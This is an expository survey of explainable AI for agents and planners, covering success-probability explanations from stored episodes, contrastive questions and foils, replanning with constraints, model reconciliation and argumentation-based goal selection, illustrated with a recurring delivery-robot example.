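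One proposal for answering deeper questions is to give the system the basic principles of the domain and have an automated planner derive the behaviour from them. The system could then answer "why?" by retracing the derivation. Since the behaviour and the explanation would come from the same process, they would be certain to match.

Early versions of the game also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep officers focused on platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. A teacher who wants to correct an agent needs answers that expose this kind of behaviour.

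### Turning stored episodes into chances of success

Agents that learn by trial and error attempt the same task many times. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use these attempts, called episodes, to explain an action by how likely it is to succeed and how many steps remain to the goal. They tested the method on two simulated grids in which the agent moves from square to square.

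A follow-up paper, *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), sets out the calculation. The agent stores every action it takes, together with the state in which it took it. For each such pair, let $T_t$ be the total number of times it occurs and $T_s$ the number of times it occurs in a run that reached the goal. The probability of success is

$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

The slides *Explainable Robotic Systems* (2023) give an example of an agent on a three-by-four grid. If someone asks the agent why it moved down from its starting square, it can answer that this gives it a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal. A person with no training in the field can understand that answer, but the action's learned value would mean little to them.

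Suppose the delivery robot tried each route 50 times during training, reaching the desk 45 times by the long route and 40 times by the short one. It could then say that it took the long route because that route succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the short one. Those figures are correct, but the robot chose the action with the higher learned value, which also reflects the penalties for time and for disturbing people, rather than comparing success rates. If it would have taken the short route without the penalty for disturbing people, that penalty was a reason for its choice that is missing from the explanation. Success rates are closer to the real reason when the only reward is for reaching the goal.

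The percentages also depend on which runs the agent counts. The stored list covers the whole learning process, including early runs in which the agent was still trying out actions. An action that works well now may have a poor record because the agent used to make mistakes after taking it.

Storing every step takes a lot of memory. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) describes two methods that use less. In the first, the agent learns the probability of success alongside its values, using an extra table or a function that approximates one. In the second, it estimates the probability directly from the learned values and needs no extra memory. The second method seems to suit tasks in which value mainly reflects the chance of success. It may suit the delivery robot less well, because a low value might mean that a route often fails,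 or that it always succeeds but disturbs many people.

### Selecting the key decisions

A complete list of actions is too long to be a useful explanation. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) describes an agent that can pick out a few important decisions because it has two ways of estimating a situation's value. One is a neural network that learns slowly and generalises across situations. The other is a small memory of particular situations for which the network's estimates are poor, each stored with its own value. The agent gives the memory a weight, $\beta$, between 0 and 1, which increases the closer the present situation is to a stored one.

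After training, the agent performs the task once more without learning. At each step, it notes the closest stored situation, the action it took and the value of $\beta$. If it used the same memory several times, it keeps only the entry with the highest $\beta$. It then drops every entry with a $\beta$ below 0.5, because the network contributed more than the memory to those judgements. This leaves a short, ordered list of situations and actions.

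Blakeman and Mareschal tested these lists by giving them to new agents. On two grid tasks, agents with a list from the end of training solved the task in about 250 episodes, a large improvement on agents without one. Lists from earlier in training also made learning faster, but the new agents usually performed worse in the end. On the grids, memories chosen at random from the same run worked almost as well as the selected ones, but selection made a large difference on a harder task, in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill.

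The researchers say their lists tell someone what the key decisions were, as distinct from why the agent made them. The method also selects situations that were hard for the network to evaluate, which may not be the ones a teacher would ask about. It might select the junction where the delivery robot turns left, but the list would contain only the junction, the turn and a value, with no mention of the people in the short corridor. The experiment shows that the lists are good instructions for another agent, but they do not need to contain reasons to serve that purpose.

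*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of summary to teams of agents. It records which agent took which action and when, and whether the team succeeded. A memory model groups similar events and then similar episodes. In a task where three agents balance a ball on a platform, it reduced 99,964 recorded events from 1,000 episodes to 3,883 patterns of action and 59 types of episode. The method then divides an episode into time intervals, keeps the actions that at least two agents took in the same interval, and merges repeats.

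In one scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II, four tanks fight an enemy group. In the summary, they move west, spread out, move west again and advance, and then concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time. Wai and colleagues tested this summary by having the tanks follow it as a script. The tanks won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% under the original policy. Without spreading out, they won only 19.8% of the time. In a study with 31 people, the median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5.

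The script therefore captured what the tanks had to do to win, at least in a scenario that the researchers class as having little randomness. It gives no reasons for those actions, because the record leaves out the state of the game. For example, Wai and colleagues interpret "west" as moving away from the enemy, but the stored events do not include the enemy's position. The method can show that the tanks had to spread out to win, but not what they were responding to when they spread out. The researchers suggest adding information about the state in future work.

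### What learned values leave out

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* argues that, in general, nobody can work out what an agent expected from the values it has learned. It claims to prove that, for any task with more than one optimal policy, nobody can recover the agent's intended outcome after training. If so, explaining what the agent expected requires a record, even though keeping one takes more resources than using the learned values alone.

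The proof uses an example in which an agent first moves up or down, and neither move earns a reward. From either place, the best next action earns 2 and the other earns 1, so going up and going down are both worth 2. Someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 cannot tell which way the agent expects to go.

This proves less than the theorem states. One example can show that no method works for every task with several optimal policies, but not that every method fails on every such task. Two optimal policies might differ only in a situation that the agent never reaches, in which case its expected outcome is clear. The paper's conclusion is broader still: it drops the condition about several optimal policies and rules out any method applied after training as a way to produce such explanations.

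The proof also assumes that the observer sees only one value. An observer with the whole table of values and an accurate model of the environment could simulate the agent by choosing the highest-valued action at each step. In the example, the simulation would show that after going up, the agent takes the action worth 2.

However, a simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. The paper gives an example from blackjack, where a player who draws too many cards goes bust and loses. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of past experience overestimated the chance of going bust, so it stopped drawing too early. Simulating the game would give the real odds and hide the mistaken expectation that explained the agent's caution. This example supports recording expectations during training more strongly than the theorem does.

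The agent builds the paper's map of expected future states alongside its values. In Q-learning, after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates the value of the action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the agent learns and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The map $H(s,a)$ is a table with an entry for every state and action. Each entry estimates how often the agent will take that action in that state after starting with $a$ in $s$, with later visits counting less if $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent updates the map at the same time as the value:

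$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right)$$

Here, $a^*$ is the highest-valued action in $s'$, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The map's update has the same form as the value's, except that it records a visit instead of a reward.

If both tables start at zero and each state and action has a fixed reward $R$, the map always accounts exactly for the value:

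$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\,R(x,b)$$

The sum runs over every state $x$ and action $b$. The equation holds at the start because both sides are zero, and each update preserves it. In the up-or-down example, both maps add up to 2 but contain different states, so they show where each choice leads. For the delivery robot, the map for the short route would include the corridor with the two people, and multiplying the map by the rewards would show how much value the robot expected to lose there.

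The agent has to learn the map during training, so a teacher cannot add it to a finished robot without retraining it. Retraining may not help, because according to the paper, intentions may not carry over even between agents with similar training.

### Similar tasks and other agents

An explanation drawn from the agent's past planning of similar tasks, as Patil suggests, can give the wrong reason. Suppose the robot took the long route in 18 of its last 20 deliveries, each time because people were in the short corridor. Today the corridor is empty, but the robot takes the long route because its map wrongly shows the corridor as closed. Based on its past episodes, the robot would say that it took the long route to avoid disturbing people. This describes its habit accurately but gives the wrong reason for today's detour. The teacher might then lower the weight on disturbing people and leave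 the map uncorrected.

A robot can safely reuse an old explanation if it first checks that the same conditions hold. Debrief saved the result of each rerun as a rule that listed the relevant features of the situation. When a later decision matched those features, Debrief applied the rule and ran new simulations only for what was different. The delivery robot could likewise reuse "there were people in the short corridor" only if today's record also shows people there.

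Past episodes can also rule out explanations that a single episode leaves open. If the robot also delivered on a day when mopping would have used less battery, saving battery was not its only objective that day. If nobody has changed its settings since, this is good evidence that saving battery is not its only objective today either. If the teacher asks what the robot usually does, the correct answer is a description of its habit.

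Patil also suggests using the histories of other agents, which can at least provide possible reasons to check. If a second robot takes the long route because it is too wide for the short corridor, the teacher can check whether width also affected the first robot's choice.

A second agent can provide better evidence if it runs the same program with the same settings as the first. The teacher could load the first agent's stored beliefs into the second and repeat the decision, as Debrief did within a single agent. This method is much less reliable for learned policies, because two policies can behave alike while predicting different outcomes.

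An agent's reason for acting can include another agent's report. If the first robot changed its route because the second reported a crowd, it can cite that report, which is among its own stored beliefs. Other agents' episodes are also useful for teaching, although Blakeman and Mareschal's results suggest taking them only from agents that have already learned the task well.

### Storage and missing steps

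Detailed records can become very large, especially maps of expected states. In a task with 500 states and six actions, like the taxi task in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, the agent learns 3,000 values, but a full set of maps has nine million entries (3,000 × 3,000). Debrief saved space by storing only what had changed between decisions. It stored several hundred items for a typical mission, while a full trace would have included more than 6,000 rule firings.

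An agent can reasonably save less if it can reconstruct what it discarded. If the robot keeps its beliefs, its weights and the version of its planner, it can recalculate the totals of 12 and 10 when someone asks, but it can't reconstruct a sensor reading that it has deleted. Summaries can also lose information, because a rare event may disappear when the agent merges similar episodes, and teachers are likely to ask about rare events.

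A large planning record can still omit why the agent chose its goal. In *Towards Explainable NPCs*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Aha designed a video-game character that scores its possible goals against several motivations, weights the scores by how urgent each motivation is, and pursues the goal with the highest result. It explains an action to its supervisor by giving its current goal and plan. The explanation omits the scores, so the supervisor doesn't learn why the character chose that goal over the others. An execution log that includes the basis for choosing a goal can support an explanation of that choice.

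If the deciding step is missing from the record, the robot can rerun its planner on the stored beliefs and tell the teacher that its answer is a reconstruction. A rerun cannot recover a random choice between options with equal totals, or show that the robot had already committed to the delivery when the spill appeared, so the robot has to record ties and commitments when they occur.

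## Contrastive questions and their foils

"Why did you deliver the parcel?" could mean "instead of mopping?", "instead of doing both jobs?" or "instead of leaving it for the porter?", and each version needs a different answer. In a question of the form "why X rather than F?", the fact X is what the agent did and the foil F is the alternative it did not do. If the teacher doesn't name the foil, the agent has to work it out. A contrastive explanation cites only what made the difference between the fact and the foil.

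An explanation can miss the question when two people have different foils in mind. A journalist supposedly asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "Because that's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

Winikoff separates contrastive questions from counterfactual ones. A contrastive question asks why the agent did what it did rather than an alternative. A counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something the agent did not do, such as "what would have happened if you had mopped?" The agent can answer the first from its reasons, but has to make a prediction to answer the second. The terms vary between papers. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, calls "why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question because Q did not happen.

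People often ask contrastive questions about plans. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive questions about a particular decision. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan, and the researchers took the foil to be a plan without it. Almost any "why" question could have that kind of foil, so these 75 are weak evidence that people have a specific alternative in mind. The other 76 are better evidence because they fall into categories with more specific foils, such as a different action or a different order.

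### The difference condition

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for answering such questions, which he called the difference condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the case of Q. The robot delivered rather than mopped because it valued delivery at 0.8 and valued mopping less. The robot need not mention that the jobs were waiting, because that was true of both.

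Another philosopher, Dennis Temple, had objected that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about two facts. Lipton replied that answering Temple's version would require a full explanation of both facts, which is more than the questioner wants. Miller illustrates the reply with a program that identifies small creatures from images. Someone who knows only that the creature has four wings can explain why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, since flies have two. They cannot fully explain the label "bee", because it also depended on the legs, eyes and stinger. Similarly, a robot that has lost its sensor readings but kept its two values can still explain why it preferred delivery to mopping.

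Miller turns the difference condition into a formal definition, using a structural causal model. This is a set of variables with equations that show how some of them depend on others. An actual cause of an event is a minimal set of variable values that made the difference: with other chosen variables held at their actual values, changing this set would have prevented the event. Let $\varphi$ be the fact and $\psi$ the foil. A contrastive cause is a pair $\langle X = x,\ X = y\rangle$, where $X$ is a set of variables, $x$ their actual values and $y$ their alternative values. It must meet five conditions:

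1. $X = x$ is at least part of an actual cause of $\varphi$.
2. $\psi$ is false in the actual situation.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, $X = y$ is at least part of an actual cause of $\psi$.
4. No variable has the same value in $x$ and $y$. This is the difference condition.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The contrast in "why a bee rather than a fly?" is that a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Legs are not part of the contrast because both have six. Miller gets from the cause to an explanation by also removing whatever the questioner already knows, so someone who has noticed the stinger needs to hear only about the wings.

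Miller informally describes the difference between the two halves of the pair as the fewest changes that would make the foil true. For the delivery robot, those changes depend on the foil. If the foil is mopping instead of delivering, valuing delivery below 0.6 would make it true. Changing the battery charge alone would not, because the robot would do neither job with less than 35 units, deliver with 35 to 74, and do both with 75 or more. If the foil is doing both jobs, the change needed is a charge of at least 75 units.

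### Three forms of contrast

Miller also draws on a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber (2002), who distinguish three forms of contrast:

| What the question compares | General form | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing with two possible properties | Why does *a* have P rather than Q? | Why did the robot deliver rather than mop? | It valued delivery more |
| Two things with different properties | Why does *a* have P while *b* has Q? | Why did this robot deliver while the other one mopped? | The other robot cannot carry parcels |
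| One thing at two times | Why does *a* have P now but Q earlier? | Why did the robot deliver today but mop yesterday? | There was no parcel yesterday |

When a question compares two possible properties of one thing, the foil is hypothetical and cannot be true at the same time as the fact. Miller uses the term "bi-factual" for questions that compare two things, or one thing at two times, because both events happened. To explain why it mopped yesterday but delivered today, the robot needs the episode records for both days and should cite only their differences. In 2021 Miller knew of no AI research that answered such questions, although people do ask them. For example, in a study of AI-assisted diagnosis in intensive care, some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, even if their diagnoses differed.

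"Why this objective and not that one?" can take either of the first two forms. If the question is about the robot, the teacher wants to know why it pursued delivery when it could have pursued mopping, and the answer is that it valued delivery more. The battery charge isn't part of the explanation, because it would have been the same whichever job the robot chose.

The teacher can also ask why the robot achieved one objective and not the other. The values explain why it delivered the parcel first, but not why it didn't mop the floor afterwards. It could have done both with a fuller battery, so the answer has to include what prevented the mopping. The delivery left the robot with 25 units, and mopping needs 40.

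The two answers suggest different corrections. A teacher who hears about the values might raise the value of mopping, and next time the floor will be dry but the parcel will be late. Hearing about the battery might instead lead the teacher to have the robot recharge between jobs, so that it gets both done.

### Removing what the fact and foil share

Winikoff uses the foil to shorten the full explanation that the BDI algorithm reads from the goal-plan tree. When the teacher asks about an action X and names a foil F, the algorithm keeps only:

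- goals that lie above X in the tree but not above F;
- the preconditions of X itself, but not those of earlier actions;
- the conditions attached to X, or to goals above X that are not also above F;
- unavailable options and preferences, from the choice at which the paths to X and F separate, down to X.

Winikoff argues that a person who asks about X is implying that X was the first action that surprised them, so the algorithm can ignore the preconditions of earlier actions.

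In the coffee scenario, the full answer to "why did you get your own card?" had six factors. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card to a colleague's. The other four, such as the wish for kitchen coffee and Ann's absence from her office, explain why the agent wanted a staff card, so they would apply equally if it had borrowed one.

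How many factors the filter removes depends on the foil. Suppose someone asks, "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" The paths to the card and the shop separate at the first choice, so the filter keeps all six factors. Some of these, such as Ann's absence and the agent's preference for its own card, do not explain why it avoided the shop. This limits how much the filter helps with competing objectives, because an agent usually chooses between objectives near the top of its tree. If two objectives are in separate trees, they have no choice in common, so the algorithm does not accept one as a foil for the other.

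A valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done in place of the fact. Checking this directly would mean searching through possible sequences of actions, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The fact and the foil must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" passes this test, but "Why did you get coffee in the kitchen instead of going to the shop?" fails because the agent had already made that choice by the time it reached the kitchen.

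If the teacher does not name a foil, the algorithm answers for every valid foil and keeps each factor that matters for at least one of them. In the coffee scenario, one valid foil is going to the shop, and all six factors matter for it. A question with an implicit foil therefore gets the full explanation, and the agent can give the short answer only if it knows the foil.

Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees, for every action and each valid foil. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, no more than five levels and between two and five branches at each goal, limits taken from a published tree for a pancake-making agent. Once full explanations had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing, so the difference increased with the length of the full explanation. Contrastive explanations were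 also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics task.

The filter can only remove factors, so the test was bound to find some reduction, and the useful result is its size. The test counts factors without checking whether they are relevant to the foil, and it covers only questions with an explicit foil.

### Planning with the foil forced in

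The filter explains why the agent did X, but does not show how F would have turned out. The agent may never have worked that out. Krarup and colleagues find out by making the planner include the foil. Their method has five steps:

1. The user asks why the plan has some feature, or why it lacks one.
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the planning problem.
3. The original planner solves the new problem.
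4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
5. The system shows both plans and their costs side by side and highlights the differences.

The user can then ask about the new plan, which may add further constraints.

In a warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move two pallets between six shelves. The original plan takes 20.003 minutes, and Jerry carries both pallets. The user notices that Tom visits shelf 6, where the second pallet is waiting, and asks why Tom doesn't load it. The foil is a plan in which Tom does load it. To force this, the system adds a new fact, "Tom has loaded the second pallet at shelf 6", which only that action can make true. It then makes the fact a goal, so any valid plan must include the action.

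The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer. The delay arises because Tom has to prepare shelf 1 and then return to shelf 6 for the pallet, and Jerry can't deliver the first pallet to shelf 6 until Tom has left. The user has to work this out from the two schedules, because the system highlights differences between the plans without identifying which difference caused the delay. Miller similarly criticises much of the research on "why not?" questions for presenting the fact and the foil without explicitly using the difference between them.

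A planner can also include the foil in a way the user did not intend. When the user asked why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the planner had Tom prepare it and then carry on much as before. The extra action achieved nothing, and the plan took 23.004 minutes. Krarup and colleagues then added facts that trace the consequences of the action and required at least one goal to depend on it, which produced a plan that took 29.003 minutes. How long the foil plan takes therefore depends on how the system interprets the foil. If the delivery robot's teacher asks why it did not pick up the mop, a planner could have the robot pick up the mop, put it down and deliver the parcel.

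Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 constrained problems from three standard planning tasks. The median increase in planning time was less than four seconds for every problem. But the planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Forbidding an action was the hardest type of constraint, with 30 failures out of 120. The researchers could not show that any of the 86 was impossible, so an agent that runs out of time should say that it found no plan with the foil, not that none exists.

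The new plan was sometimes better than the original. In one case, replacing a single action reduced the plan's duration from about 256 to 171 time units. The planner does not always find the best plan, and a constraint can steer it towards a better one. If the teacher's foil is better, the agent should admit that it had not found that plan.

Replanning shows how the foil compares with the fact now, whether or not the agent compared them when it acted. If the delivery robot never considered mopping, the new plan might justify the delivery but would not explain why the robot chose it.

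Krarup and colleagues also tried the system with 20 people. Ten saw the differences and costs highlighted, and were on the whole somewhat satisfied with the explanations. The other ten saw the same kind of plans without highlighting, and their median answer was neutral. Since both groups received new plans, the result supports highlighting the differences but gives little evidence of whether replanning helps. Some participants still wanted the system to give the logic behind an action, or to explain it in a sentence.

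*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes how a robot can produce such sentences when it has two valid plans, for example because someone asked for "a drink" without saying which. The robot stores each plan's cost, expected duration and number of tasks, uses rules to infer which plan is better in each respect, and then describes only the differences. In the paper's tests, these explanations used less information than those of an earlier method not designed for comparisons, so they took less time to communicate. The delivery robot could say that the long route takes four minutes more and disturbs two fewer people. It would still have to add that it treats disturbing one person as equivalent to three extra minutes, because the differences alone do not show which route is better.

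### When the teacher's picture of the task is wrong

Suppose the teacher believes the robot started with 80 units of battery. The two jobs need 75 units together, so the teacher expects the robot to do both and asks why it delivered the parcel and did not mop. "I valued the delivery more" is true, but the teacher will still expect both jobs next time. The robot needs to say that it started with only 60 units.

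Miller makes a similar point about impossible foils. If the foil could not have happened, there is no difference to cite, and the agent should say that it was impossible. In other cases, the teacher does not know a relevant rule. Suppose the robot fetches a key card instead of entering a locked ward. If the teacher does not know that the ward needs a card, that rule is the explanation. A teacher who does know it can infer that the robot had no card, so on Miller's definition there is nothing left to explain.

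Model reconciliation applies this idea to whole plans. Krarup and colleagues trace it to work by Chakraborti and others (2017). The agent looks for differences between its model of the task and the teacher's that it can correct to make its plan understandable. To keep the explanation short, it can look for the smallest set of corrections that would lead the teacher to expect what it did, trying single corrections first, then pairs, and so on.

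For example, the teacher might have three false beliefs: that the battery held 80 units, that the robot values mopping at 0.7 and that the spill is in the kitchen. If the robot corrects only the value or only the location, the teacher still expects it to do both jobs. If it corrects only the battery level, the teacher sees that it could do only one job and expects the delivery, because the delivery is worth 0.8 and mopping 0.7. The explanation therefore needs to mention only the battery. If the teacher had believed that mopping was worth 0.9, the robot would have had to correct both the battery level and the value.

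The smallest correction leaves the teacher's other mistakes in place, and these can cause trouble later. The teacher still thinks mopping is worth 0.7, and might lower the value of delivery to 0.65 to make the robot mop first. The robot would still deliver first, because mopping is worth only 0.6.

Reconciliation also requires the agent to know what the teacher believes. According to Krarup and colleagues, the earlier work assumes that the planner knows or learns the person's model. Their own method doesn't assume this, and instead lets the person explore by adding constraints. A teacher who believed the 80-unit figure could ask for a plan that includes both jobs. The planner would fail to find one, but the method does not explain failures, so the teacher might never discover that the battery was the reason.

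The mistake may also be in the robot's model. If its map shows the short corridor as closed but the teacher walked through it that morning, correcting the teacher would pass the robot's error on to them. Krarup and colleagues allow for the user to conclude that the planner's model is deficient and reject its plan. The robot can make such errors easier to spot by giving the source of its belief, such as "my map, last updated on Monday, shows the short corridor as closed".

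### When the agent guesses the wrong foil

An agent that has to guess an implicit foil may guess wrongly and leave out what the person wanted to know. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula once the first side is ready. For its contrastive explanation, the robot assumed that the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so it said only "I did this because I have a spatula". Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which the explanation left out. People in the experiment preferred the full explanation in this scenario, and Winikoff suggests this was likely because the foil was unexpected.

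Answering for every valid foil would reduce this risk but make the explanation longer. It would still miss any foil that is not in the agent's tree. If the delivery robot's tree has no option to wait, the explanation will not cover the foil "instead of waiting until the corridor was clear".

Winikoff recommends having the user state the foil. The robot could ask "instead of what?" when several foils are plausible and would lead to different answers. If asking would be a nuisance, the robot can name the foil in its answer: "I delivered the parcel instead of mopping because I valued the delivery more." A teacher who meant "instead of doing both" can then see the misunderstanding and ask again.

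## Why one goal was pursued and another was not

When the teacher asks why the robot delivered the parcel instead of mopping, a full answer explains why it couldn't do both jobs and why it chose delivery. It couldn't do both because together they need 35 + 40 = 75 units of battery and it had 60. It chose delivery because it valued delivery at 0.8 and mopping at 0.6.

The explanation needs both the robot's battery shortage and its values. The robot had to choose between the jobs because it lacked the charge to do both, and it left the spill because it valued mopping less. A robot with the same shortage that valued mopping more would have mopped the floor and left the parcel.

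### Three kinds of conflict

*An Argumentation-based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski, 2020) describes an agent that can explain why it did or didn't select a particular goal. The agent starts with a set of possible goals, each with one or more plans for reaching it and a preference value above 0 and at most 1. It works out which goals conflict and selects a compatible set to pursue.

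The method borrows from formal argumentation, the study of which arguments a reasoner can accept together when some of them attack others. It treats each plan as an argument for its goal. Two plans attack each other if the agent should not carry out both, and this can happen in three ways, which the researchers take from earlier work by Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007):

| Kind of conflict | Why the agent should not carry out both plans | Example for the delivery robot |
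|---|---|---|
| Incompatible ends | Their results contradict each other | Leaving a fire door open to air the corridor, and keeping the same door closed for safety |
| Shared resources | There is not enough of something for both | Delivering the parcel and mopping the spill on 60 units of battery |
| Redundant plans | Both reach the same goal | Taking the parcel by the short route and also by the long route |

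A teacher who knows the kind of conflict can tell what would help. A bigger battery would let the robot both deliver and mop, but it would not help if the robot had to keep a door open and closed at the same time. Redundant plans need no remedy, because the robot loses nothing by carrying out only one of them.

### When plans conflict but goals do not

If two plans conflict, the agent may still be able to pursue both goals by using another plan. In this method, two goals therefore conflict only if every plan for one conflicts with every plan for the other.

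The paper's example is a cleaning robot called BOB, which has found some dirt and detected a fault in itself. BOB has 90 units of battery. It can clean by picking up the dirt, which takes 70 units, or by mopping, which takes 60. To get the fault fixed, it can go to the workshop, which takes 30 units, or wait for a mechanic, which takes none.

| | Go to the workshop (30) | Wait for the mechanic (0) |
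|---|---|---|
| **Pick up the dirt (70)** | Conflict: needs 100 units, and the ends are incompatible | No conflict: needs 70 units |
| **Mop (60)** | Conflict: needs only 90 units, but the ends are incompatible | No conflict: needs 60 units |

Both cleaning plans conflict with going to the workshop, but neither conflicts with waiting for the mechanic. Cleaning and getting fixed are therefore compatible goals, and BOB pursues both. In the scenario in the paper's introduction, BOB gives up the cleaning to get itself fixed, but that could not happen with these figures.

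Under the rule, the delivery robot's "I couldn't do both" is a claim about all its plans. Delivering and mopping need 75 units whichever route it takes. If it could instead dry the floor with a cloth for 20 units, delivering and drying would need 55. The robot could then have done both jobs, and a battery shortage would no longer explain the wet floor.

The method can report a conflict that did not affect what the agent did. Its explanation of why BOB cleaned lists every kind of conflict between any cleaning plan and going to the workshop, so it includes both incompatible ends and a shortage of resources. But BOB mops, and the shortage arises only if it picks up the dirt instead. A user told about the shortage might fit a bigger battery, and BOB still could not combine mopping with a trip to the workshop.

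### Selecting a set of goals and explaining the result

Once the agent knows which goals conflict, it lists every set of goals that contains no conflict, adds up the preference values in each set and pursues the set with the highest total. BOB has five goals, because the method also counts the sub-goals of picking up the dirt, mopping and being in the workshop. These form 14 compatible sets, including the empty one. The set with the highest total contains cleaning, mopping and getting fixed.

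Counting sub-goals can distort the choice. If the delivery robot's plan for mopping had two sub-goals, fetching the mop and filling the bucket, each worth 0.2, and its plan for delivering had none, mopping would total 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. The robot would mop even though it values the delivery more. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues mention adding up only the main goals as an alternative, which would avoid this.

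A user can ask two questions about the result: WHY, for a goal the agent pursued, and WHY_NOT, for one it did not. The agent answers by applying six rules, each with its own sentence template. It can say that:

- the goal was pursued because it conflicted with nothing;
- the goal was pursued because the agent preferred it to a conflicting goal;
- the goal was not pursued because the agent preferred a conflicting goal;
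- the goal was pursued although a conflicting goal had the same preference value;
- the goal was pursued because it belonged to the set with the highest total; or
- the goal was not pursued because it did not belong to that set.

If the delivery robot's teacher asked WHY_NOT about mopping, the robot would answer that mopping and delivering conflict over resources, that it preferred delivering, and that mopping was not in the best set. This answer gives the kind of conflict but not the figures of 75 and 60. The researchers leave locating the exact point of conflict to future work.

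The rules can contradict one another. BOB prefers picking up the dirt to being in the workshop, which is an argument that it pursued picking up. But picking up is not in the best set, which is an argument that it did not. The argument about the best set always wins, because the agent used the best set to make its choice. A partial explanation gives only the winning arguments, while a complete one also includes the defeated arguments and shows what defeated them.

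Explanations become less informative when a goal loses to a combination of other goals. Suppose the delivery robot has two more jobs:

| Job | Battery needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 35 | 0.8 |
| Mop the spill | 40 | 0.6 |
| Water the plants | 25 | 0.4 |
| Empty the bins | 25 | 0.3 |

On a day with no parcel, the robot can either mop, worth 0.6, or water the plants and empty the bins, worth 0.7 together. It does the two jobs and leaves the spill, although it values mopping more than either job alone. In the partial answer to WHY_NOT, the robot would say only that mopping did not belong to the best set. In the complete answer, it would add that it preferred mopping to watering and to emptying the bins, which makes the choice look stranger. Neither answer includes the comparison of 0.7 with 0.6, which determined the choice.

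Ties cause a similar problem. If delivering and mopping both had a preference value of 0.7 and the robot delivered, the template would produce the explanation that it pursued the delivery because the two goals had the same preference value. That reason would apply equally if the robot had mopped instead, so it cannot explain why the robot chose to deliver.

### The stage at which a goal stopped

A robot may leave a spill without comparing mopping with another job, for example because it has not detected the spill or its mop is broken. *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) distinguishes these cases by how far the goal progressed. It uses an extended version of the BDI model in which a goal passes through four stages, in a fixed order, before the agent acts on it. *Geração de Explicações Contrastivas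 para Seleção de Objetivos em Agentes BDI* (Jasinski, 2022), a master's thesis in English, describes the method in more detail.

| Stage | What the agent checks | Status after passing | Why the delivery robot might stop here and leave the spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Is there a reason to have this goal? | Active | It has not noticed the spill |
| Evaluation | Does anything rule the goal out? | Pursuable | It has less than 40 units of battery |
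| Deliberation | Does the goal conflict with a preferred one? | Chosen | It prefers to deliver the parcel |
| Checking | Does the agent have what it needs to carry out a plan? | Executive | It has no plan that works in that corridor |

Each cause in the last column needs a different correction. For example, a teacher who raised the value of mopping would help only if the mopping goal had reached deliberation but gone no further.

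A goal can also fall back from pursuable to active. Before the delivery, nothing rules out mopping, but the agent chooses the delivery over it during deliberation. Afterwards, the battery is too low for mopping to pass evaluation, so the goal drops back to active. The agent's answer to "Why aren't you mopping?" therefore changes from its preference for the delivery to its low battery.

The method explains a goal's status with one of three patterns. Let $K$ be everything the agent believed at the time.

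- **Positive pattern.** The goal lacked support. If $S$ is the set of beliefs that a supporting rule requires, the explanation is the part of $S$ that the agent did not believe, $S \setminus K$.
- **Negative pattern.** Something blocked the goal. If $N$ is the set of beliefs that could block it, the explanation is the part of $N$ that the agent did believe, $N \cap K$.
- **Preference pattern.** The goal conflicted with another goal, or a set of goals, that the agent preferred.

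Activation and checking use the positive pattern, evaluation uses the negative pattern, and deliberation uses the preference pattern. In each reasoning cycle, the agent logs which goals changed status and which beliefs it added or removed. To find $K$, it starts from its initial beliefs and applies the logged belief changes in order through the cycle before the one in question. It stops there because it updates its beliefs only after selecting goals.

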